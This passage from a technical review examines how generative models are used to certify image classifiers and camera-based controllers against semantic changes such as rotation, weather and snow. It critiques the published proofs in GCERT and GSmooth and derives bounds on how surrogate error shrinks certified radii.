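Continuity, as Yuan and colleagues define it, requires a constant C for which

(1/C)·‖z − z′‖ ≤ d( g(z), g(z′) ) ≤ C·‖z − z′‖ for all codes z and z′.

Here d is the difference in meaning between two pictures, which they leave without a formula. Nearby codes should give similar pictures, and different codes should give different ones. To encourage this, they retrain the generator with an extra penalty. Training draws two random codes z₀ and z₁ and a code z_λ that lies a share λ of the way between them, then penalises

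‖ g(z_λ) − λ·g(z₁) − (1 − λ)·g(z₀) ‖.

(The published formula has the opposite sign on the last term, apparently a misprint.)

This penalty is zero only if the middle picture is a pixel-by-pixel blend of the other two. Halfway between an upright digit and the same digit turned by 90°, the blend shows two faint overlapping digits rather than one digit at 45°. The generator's original training continues alongside the penalty and pushes the generator toward realistic pictures. The result is a compromise between a blend and a realistic picture, and no theorem limits how far it can be from either.

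In their proof of continuity, Yuan and colleagues assume what they need to show. They state that the penalty limits the generator's gradients, assume upper and lower limits on them, and derive C from these limits. The upper limit requires no retraining, because any finite network of linear layers and ReLUs has a finite Lipschitz constant, although the constant may be huge. The lower limit conflicts with another part of GCERT, which relies on directions that barely change the picture. Two distant codes along such a direction give nearly the same picture, so C would have to be very large.

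They also measured C on 10,000 inputs and found values from 2 to 5, depending on the dataset. Like the sampled gradients in CLEVER, these measurements can miss the worst case, so although the training encourages continuity, nobody has proved it for the trained generators.

Even if continuity were proved, it would limit only how fast the images change, not which images appear. A turning face could slowly gain a pair of glasses, then slowly lose them, and still satisfy the condition. The generator could also move smoothly between the endpoints while skipping some real intermediate views. The inequality does not rule out either problem, though Yuan and colleagues argue that continuity does.

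Their tests are better evidence, at least for simple geometric changes. They generated pictures at random points along segments for translation, rotation, scaling and shearing, and measured the smallest rectangle enclosing the object. In all 10,000 checks for each change and range, the intermediate picture stayed within the intended limits. No such measurement exists for faces and weather, so the evidence for those changes is example pictures.

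GCERT is therefore complete only for the images its generator produces, not for real ones. If the networks are piecewise linear and the verifier analyzes them exactly, it will find a proof whenever the classifier labels every image on the segment correctly, whether or not the retraining succeeded.

The same distinction matters when comparing GCERT with DeepG, an earlier verifier that uses the formula for rotation. GCERT's bounds on the pixels of rotated digits were about 40% narrower on average. But DeepG's bounds contain the real rotations, while GCERT's contain the generator's versions of them, so the narrower bounds aren't necessarily better.

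### Faces, weather and artistic styles

Yuan and colleagues used exact verification to find how far they could transform MNIST digits before the label changed. The classifiers had three to six layers, and verifying each picture took 1.0 to 3.9 seconds. The average tolerance for rotation was 41° for the simplest network and 72° for a six-layer one, or 90° after training on transformed digits.

For face recognition, they used pictures of 64 by 64 pixels and a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They altered one picture in each of 100 pairs and calculated limits on the share of the segment that kept the original answer:

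| Change | Lower limit (%) | Upper limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the face | 97.6 | 100 |
| Hair colour | 95.0 | 98.1 |
| Nose size | 90.3 | 95.2 |
| Eyes closed, opened or behind glasses | 60.3 | 69.7 |

The strong effect of the eyes is plausible, since they help identify a person. However, these figures are shares of a path through the latent space. They would be probabilities only if real changes were spread evenly along that path, which is unlikely for a change like closing the eyes.

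The weather test is the closest in this line of work to the car in the snowstorm. It used 500 road pictures of 256 by 128 pixels and a network that chooses a steering angle. The generator was a CycleGAN, which learns from separate collections of pictures in clear and bad weather, so nobody has to photograph the same scene twice. It takes a picture and a strength between 0 and 1 as inputs. These are the percentages of pictures for which the steering decision provably stayed the same:

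| Weather | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| Fog | 96.2 | 75.2 | 61.7 |

These proofs used AI², a sound but incomplete verifier that can handle larger pictures. The results are therefore lower bounds on the steering network's robustness to the generated weather, and some failures may come from AI² rather than the network. Yuan and colleagues list weather among the changes for which GCERT makes complete certification possible, but this experiment didn't use complete certification.

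A last comparison used a larger ResNet-type face-recognition network and matched different changes by the average amount they altered the affected pixels. Artistic styles, weather-like filters and local changes such as closed eyes disturbed the network most. Rotations and other geometric changes had little effect.

### Verification compared with smoothing

Smoothing clearly scales better than verification. Zhang and colleagues smoothed a standard ResNet-50 over a StyleGAN code, whereas Yuan and colleagues found in 2023 that verifiers could not handle face images of 256 by 256 pixels. Verifiers have improved since. The main track of the 2026 contest included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of its tasks change only a single pixel. The number of latent dimensions remains a separate problem. Wu and colleagues verified eight dimensions at very small radii, and GCERT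 avoids the problem by certifying one direction at a time.

A verifier's result doesn't depend on random samples. Yuan and colleagues consider this essential for uses such as driving and dismiss probabilistic certificates as too risky. Their objection seems too strong, since smoothing's sampling error can be as low as one wrong certificate in a thousand, and the mismatch between generated and real weather probably causes much more error.

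Verifiers can also be wrong in practice. In 2024, Brix and colleagues reported that Marabou had given unsound results on another benchmark, because the commercial optimiser it relied on could report that no counterexample existed when one did. Rounding is another difficulty, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that earlier contests tolerated small violations of a task's conditions, so a proof and a counterexample for the same task could both count as correct. They tightened the rules in 2026, but results very close to the boundary still depend on the software that runs the network.

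Smoothing certifies a majority vote, whereas verification certifies f itself, which needs only one run on the snowy picture. As with GSmooth, calculating the certificate requires the clean picture, so engineers would have to verify f in advance on a collection of clear scenes.

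## How errors in the learned transformation weaken the guarantee

Smoothing and verification both prove facts about τ̂, the network that approximates the snow transformation. Extending such a proof to τ, the true snow transformation, requires a bound on the fidelity error ε. GSmooth comes closest to addressing this requirement, with a theorem about how ε reduces the certified radius, but the theorem's proof has serious gaps.

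### Missing, extra and unfamiliar pictures

A learned transformation can miss real changes, which then fall outside the certificate, or add unrealistic pictures, which lower certified accuracy. For handwritten digits with added noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, a formula describes the true set of altered pictures exactly, so Wong and Kolter could measure how far their generators went beyond it. A generator with fully connected layers and one with convolutional layers approximated the noisy digits about equally well, with errors of 0.25 and 0.27. But the worst pictures found in their learned sets had errors of 0.65 for the fully connected generator and 0.35 for the convolutional one. A certificate for the fully connected generator would have to cover much more distant pictures without covering more of the real noise.

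The same problem affects controllers that rely on a camera, such as an automatic braking system. To verify one, researchers replace the camera with a generator that produces the image the camera would capture from each position. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a GAN that takes the position and a random code with a generator that takes only the position. On a pole-balancing task, the verifier's bounds on the safety margin were 69 times wider with the GAN. Its random code has no physical meaning, so the verifier has to allow a wide range of codes, including many that produce background changes the camera would never capture.

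Without a code, however, a generator draws only one picture for each position, so it can't represent changes in lighting or weather. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) make this objection in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* and keep a few code numbers, each tied to a physical quantity such as the lighting. This seems the better compromise for weather, because a proof about a range of codes then refers to a range of conditions that people can recognise.

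A third problem arises when the clean picture is unlike the training data, perhaps because it comes from a different camera or country. The generator may then miss real changes and produce false ones, and its error on familiar pictures doesn't show how often this will happen. One reason Yang and colleagues give for certifying without a generator is that a generator needs enough data from the right domain. That data may not need to include many altered copies of each picture. For rotated, shifted and rescaled digits, Wong and Kolter found that one altered copy per digit gave as low an error as an unlimited supply. A sufficient variety of scenes is probably harder to obtain.

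### GSmooth's correction for surrogate error

Theorem 3 of Hao and colleagues assumes that the surrogate's picture is always within a small distance ε of the true one. It then states that there is a constant A for which

R_real > R(1 − Aε),

where R is the certified radius for the surrogate and R_real the radius for the true transformation. A depends on how steeply the surrogate's layers F₁ and F₂ respond to their inputs, but not on the classifier. If A were 2 and ε were 0.1, at least 80% of the radius would remain.

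Hao and colleagues say the error's effect can be ignored in practice and that their certified accuracies already include the correction. But they don't report A or ε for any transformation, so nobody can check the size of the correction. They also don't say whether they used the largest error or an average over test pictures. The theorem requires the largest error, whereas the surrogate's training minimises an average. An average error of 0.1 could mean an error of 1 on one picture in ten and none on the rest.

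The proof has another problem. It compares how quickly the smoothed score changes with ξ under the true transformation and under the surrogate, and bounds the difference by multiplying the distance between the two transformed pictures by a second derivative of the classifier's score. This bound is correct only if, as ξ increases, the two pictures also change at the same rate, and they can be close together without doing so.

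For example, suppose the true picture differs from the surrogate's by 0.01·sin(1000ξ) in some direction. The two are never more than 0.01 apart, but their rates of change can differ by as much as 10. Pixelation, which GSmooth certifies, has a similar problem because the picture changes abruptly whenever the block size changes, and a network with a smooth output can only approximate this with a steep but continuous change.

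The next step has a second problem. Each integration by parts moves one derivative from the classifier to the noise density. Removing a second derivative from the classifier therefore requires integrating by parts twice, but the published inequality has the form that integrating once would give.

The inequality can fail when there is a single noise parameter θ. If the classifier answers "stop sign" when θ is within one standard deviation σ of zero, and something else otherwise, the right side of the inequality is zero because the positive and negative values of θ cancel. The quantity it is supposed to bound is about −0.48/σ², whose absolute value is greater than zero. Integrating a second time would give a valid bound, but that bound would depend on the noise level, which is not among the quantities that determine A in the theorem.

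The conclusion itself can't hold without a further assumption. For any A, let ε = 1/(2A), so that the theorem preserves at least half of the radius R. Take an image whose correct label leads so narrowly that an error of size ε can change the prediction. If the true transformation differs from the surrogate by nearly ε as soon as ξ moves away from zero, the predicted label can change at almost zero strength, yet the theorem still guarantees robustness up to at least R/2. Assuming that the two transformations also change at similar rates would rule out this example, but Hao and colleagues neither assume nor measure this.

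### A simpler bound

A different argument gives a bound that doesn't depend on rates of change. The derivation is new, but it uses the limit on how fast a smoothed score can change that Hao and colleagues prove in the appendix of the GSmooth paper.

GSmooth uses the received image x′ only through its hidden features F₂(x′), to which it adds noise of standard deviation σ₂. If these features move by a distance d, Φ⁻¹ of any label's average score changes by at most d/σ₂. This follows from the standard argument for randomized smoothing, applied to the hidden features instead of the image.

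Let L be the Lipschitz constant of F₂. If the true picture is within ε of the surrogate's, their features are at most Lε apart. The error therefore costs the winning label at most Lε/σ₂, on top of the M*‖ξ‖ that the transformation costs. Writing m for half the gap between Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B), the label is safe as long as

M*‖ξ‖ + Lε/σ₂ < m,

which gives

R_real ≥ R − Lε/(σ₂M*).

The radius R shrinks by a fixed amount rather than by a share of its size, so images with small radii lose their certificates first. Here too, ε must be the largest error over all the transformation strengths covered.

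With L = 1, σ₂ = 0.2, M* = 2.24 and m = 1.645 (which corresponds to p_A = 0.95), the radius is 0.74 if there is no error. An error of ε = 0.1 subtracts 0.5 from m and reduces the radius to 0.51. If the surrogate is also off by 0.1 at strength zero, where it should return the clean picture, another 0.5 is subtracted and the radius falls to 0.29.

An ε of 0.1 is very small for a whole picture. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a typical (root-mean-square) error of e per value adds up to a distance of e·√3072, or about 55e. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and no error at strength zero, the example gives:

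| Typical error per colour value | Distance ε | Remaining radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.0011 (rounding to 256 levels) | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 0.004 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | none |

Saving a picture in an ordinary file format, with 256 levels per colour, reduces the radius by about a fifth. The certificate disappears at a typical error of 0.006, or one and a half levels. Even if p_A were 0.999, it would disappear at a typical error of less than three levels.

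GSmooth's certificates may still be correct despite these figures. The bound assumes that the whole error pushes the features in the most harmful direction, but a surrogate that slightly softens an edge may barely affect the label. L could also be well below 1. However, a proof must cover the most harmful direction unless it can be ruled out, and the published results include no values of L or ε that would keep the loss small.

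The bound can also be too strict when the surrogate's only fault is a wrong scale. If the true blur at strength 1.0 looks exactly like the surrogate's at 1.1, the true and surrogate pictures at strength 1.0 may be far apart, yet the true radius is only 9% smaller. A better bound would compare each true picture with the closest one the surrogate can make at any nearby strength. This is the idea behind Wong and Kolter's necessary subset property, which requires only that some code come close.

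### The autoencoder's error as a distance

Wong and Kolter report a mean squared error of 0.005 for CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √(0.005 × 3072), or about 3.9. In their detailed results, 0.005 is the error with the encoder's own code, and the error is 0.006 after a further search that should have lowered it. An error of 0.006 corresponds to a distance of about 4.3.

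The conversion depends on the scale of the pixel values, and the errors on noisy digits suggest a different scale. Uniform noise of up to 0.3 has a mean square of 0.03, but the digit generators had an error of about 0.32 for random codes. These figures would be consistent if the pixel values had first been divided by their standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for these digits.

If the CIFAR-10 values were rescaled in the same way, the distance would be only about 1. Such rescaling seems unlikely, because the error of 0.029 for random codes would then imply that two severe corruptions typically differ by just 11 brightness levels out of 255. Swapping fog for pixelation should make a larger difference.

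The error of 3.9 is far larger than the radii of the usual pixel certificates for CIFAR-10, which are mostly between 0.25 and 1. A certificate of radius 0.5 around each generated picture would include the real one only if the squared error were below about 0.00008 per value, about 1/60 of the reported error. The lighting photographs have about 70,000 colour values, so their squared error of 0.006 per value corresponds to a distance of about 20 on the same scale.

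In principle, a verifier could include the error in the property it has to prove, by requiring

f(g(z, x) + e) = y for every permitted code z and every e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε.

A proof of this would cover every real picture within ε of a generated one, but the verifier would have to handle 3,072 dimensions in addition to the code. With ε = 3.9 the property would probably be false anyway, since a change of that length can alter the label of almost any picture.

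### What held-out pairs can establish

Because snow has no formula, a limit on ε has to come from held-out pairs of real clean and altered pictures. A pair is a *miss* if the generator's best picture is further than some fixed distance from the real altered picture. If the true miss rate is p, then n independent pairs contain no misses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So if n pairs contain no misses, the miss rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

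For Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 test set, n in the rule is 10,000. The test set has 120,000 pairs, but they come from 10,000 pictures with 12 corruptions each, and corruptions of the same picture aren't independent. The longest latent code among the test pairs had length 26.6, inside the learned set's radius of 28. So, with 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of pictures have a code outside the learned set for at least one of the 12 corruptions.

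Another of their generators, trained on pairs of corrupted pictures, failed this test. Its radius was also 28, the length of the longest code in the validation set, but one test pair had a code of length 29.6. A radius set to the maximum over 1,000 validation pictures can be expected to miss an occasional new picture, and the rule allows for a miss rate of up to 0.3% in such a case.

The generated picture can be inaccurate even when its code is inside the radius. If a miss is a pixel distance above 0.5, the average error of 3.9 suggests that most pairs would be misses. The lighting test set has only 30 scenes, so the true miss rate could be nearly 10% even if the test found no misses.

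Even at a miss rate of 0.03%, a car that processes ten pictures a second would have a miss about once every five and a half minutes. Lowering the limit on the miss rate to one in a million would take about three million independent pairs.

*Conformal prediction* supports a similar argument without fixing the distance in advance. With 999 held-out pairs, one sorts the errors and sets ε to the 990th smallest. The probability that a new pair from the same source has an error above ε is then at most 1%. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies this method to verifying systems that act on what they perceive, with predictions that depend on the system's state.

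With such an ε in the simpler bound, the chance that the certificate is wrong because of the surrogate is at most 1% for a randomly drawn picture and change. The certificate no longer covers every real change up to a given strength.

The same pairs could test the classifier directly, without a generator or a proof. If the classifier labelled all n altered pictures correctly, its error rate would be below 3/n. The generator still has two advantages. Its error doesn't depend on the classifier, so one set of pairs can serve for many classifiers, while repeated direct tests on the same pairs gradually turn them into training data. The proof also covers every strength of change between those in the pairs, provided the generator is accurate there.

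Both kinds of test apply only to the conditions in which the pairs were collected. For example, results from a thousand pictures of snow in one city don't bound the miss rate for snow in another city or for an icy lens.

### Controllers that see through a generator

Verification of camera-based controllers has the same gap. Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system with the generator, and that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera. Their experiments use a simulator in place of a real camera.

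In their main test, a car must brake before it reaches an obstacle. They divide the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and try to prove each one safe for every picture the generator can make. With an existing GAN that draws grey pictures, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. With their own colour generator, they have so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498, which leaves 1,825 undecided.

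The complete result therefore concerns the less faithful generator, the GAN. Its typical error was 0.186 per pixel, compared with 0.118 per colour value for the new generator, and it largely lost the structure of the scene. Even an error of 0.118 corresponds to a distance of about 6.5 for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the pixel values run from −1 to 1, as the network's output does. Both distances are much too large for a pixel certificate to cover.

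The proof also covers conditions that can't occur. Akinwande and colleagues keep the lighting and weather fixed during each training drive but let them change freely at every step of the verification, so in the proof the light can jump from one extreme to the other 20 times a second. Covering these extra conditions makes the safe cells more trustworthy, but some of the failures may depend on impossible jumps.

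A generator's error over the whole picture is a poor guide to whether a controller will behave the same way on generated pictures as on real ones. Geng and colleagues trained one generator to match the camera's pictures and another to match both the pictures and the controller's actions. On a task in which a car has to climb a hill, the second generator had a slightly higher squared picture error (0.0029 compared with 0.0023). But its average error in the controller's action was 0.018 instead of 0.248, and the car's simulated path deviated from the true one by 0.07% instead of 3.05%.

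For a classifier f, the corresponding test measures how often f gives a real picture and its imitation different labels. This test ignores differences that don't change f's label, and would often be much less strict than a limit on pixel distance.

Training a generator to agree with the network under test can make its pictures less accurate. Geng and colleagues saw a large drop in picture accuracy when they gave the controller's actions a very large weight, although the actions stayed close. They describe the resulting generator as fitting the controller rather than the camera, and it may not be suitable for testing other controllers. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this problem by training on the pictures alone.

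A proven limit on the action error would be enough to extend these proofs to the camera. In the braking model, full braking adds 5.4 m/s² of deceleration. If the generator never changed the braking command by more than 0.05, deceleration would change by at most 0.27 m/s², and the verifier could treat this change as an outside disturbance. Akinwande and colleagues already include a disturbance term in their equations, but they set it to zero in both benchmarks. The errors that Geng and colleagues measured are averages, so they can't supply the limit.

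A statistical limit would have to hold throughout a drive. The braking test has 238 steps, so if the risks of the individual steps are added up, each step's risk would have to be about 0.02% to keep the total below 5%. Conformal prediction needs at least 4,760 independent pairs to reach that risk level.

Scale is another obstacle. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) trains and verifies controllers with an image generator, but so far only with fairly low-resolution greyscale images and a generator with a small latent code. Such images lack much of the detail where a generator's errors would appear.

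### Relying on a certificate

Statistical limits on ε assume that real changes arrive at random. An attacker can instead search for a change that the generator misses, and once the attacker finds one, a miss rate of 0.03% offers no protection against it.

Cullen and colleagues argue more generally that certificates don't yet make a system secure. In most experiments the researchers know the correct label, but a deployed system doesn't, so it can't tell whether a certificate protects a correct label or a wrong one. Cullen and colleagues therefore consider a missing certificate the only reliable information a user can act on.

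They also warn that certificates can help an attacker, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker who knows the radius knows where not to search, and earlier work by Cullen and others used this information to guide attacks. A published generator could help an attacker in a similar way, because it shows which changes the certificate doesn't cover.

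Natural changes such as snow aren't chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses, so this second warning matters less for them. The risk of misplaced confidence applies to both natural and adversarial changes. Cullen and colleagues fear that people who hear the word "guarantee" will leave out other safeguards, and a guarantee about generated snow is especially easy to mistake for one about real snow.

### Learning from counterexamples

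Wu and colleagues accept that their guarantee depends on the generator, but argue that verification helps improve the generator. When a proof fails because of a real counterexample, the verifier returns the picture that the classifier got wrong. If the picture looks like plausible fog, the classifier needs more training. If it doesn't, the generator is at fault, and the picture shows where it needs more data. A successful proof still shows that the classifier handles a large family of pictures.

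Checking whether a failure is real works best when the latent code has a physical meaning. A failure found by Akinwande and colleagues comes with a distance, a speed and a set of conditions, so an engineer can recreate the scene in the simulator and check whether the controller fails there too. They cite a 2026 study in which failures found in a learned model of a robot's surroundings also occurred on the real robot. A random GAN code doesn't describe conditions to recreate, so a person has to judge the picture by eye.

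To find the kinds of real snow that the generator never makes, researchers need to take new photographs in conditions that the training data left out, and search for the closest match to each one that the generator can produce. Counterexamples cannot reveal these missing kinds of snow.
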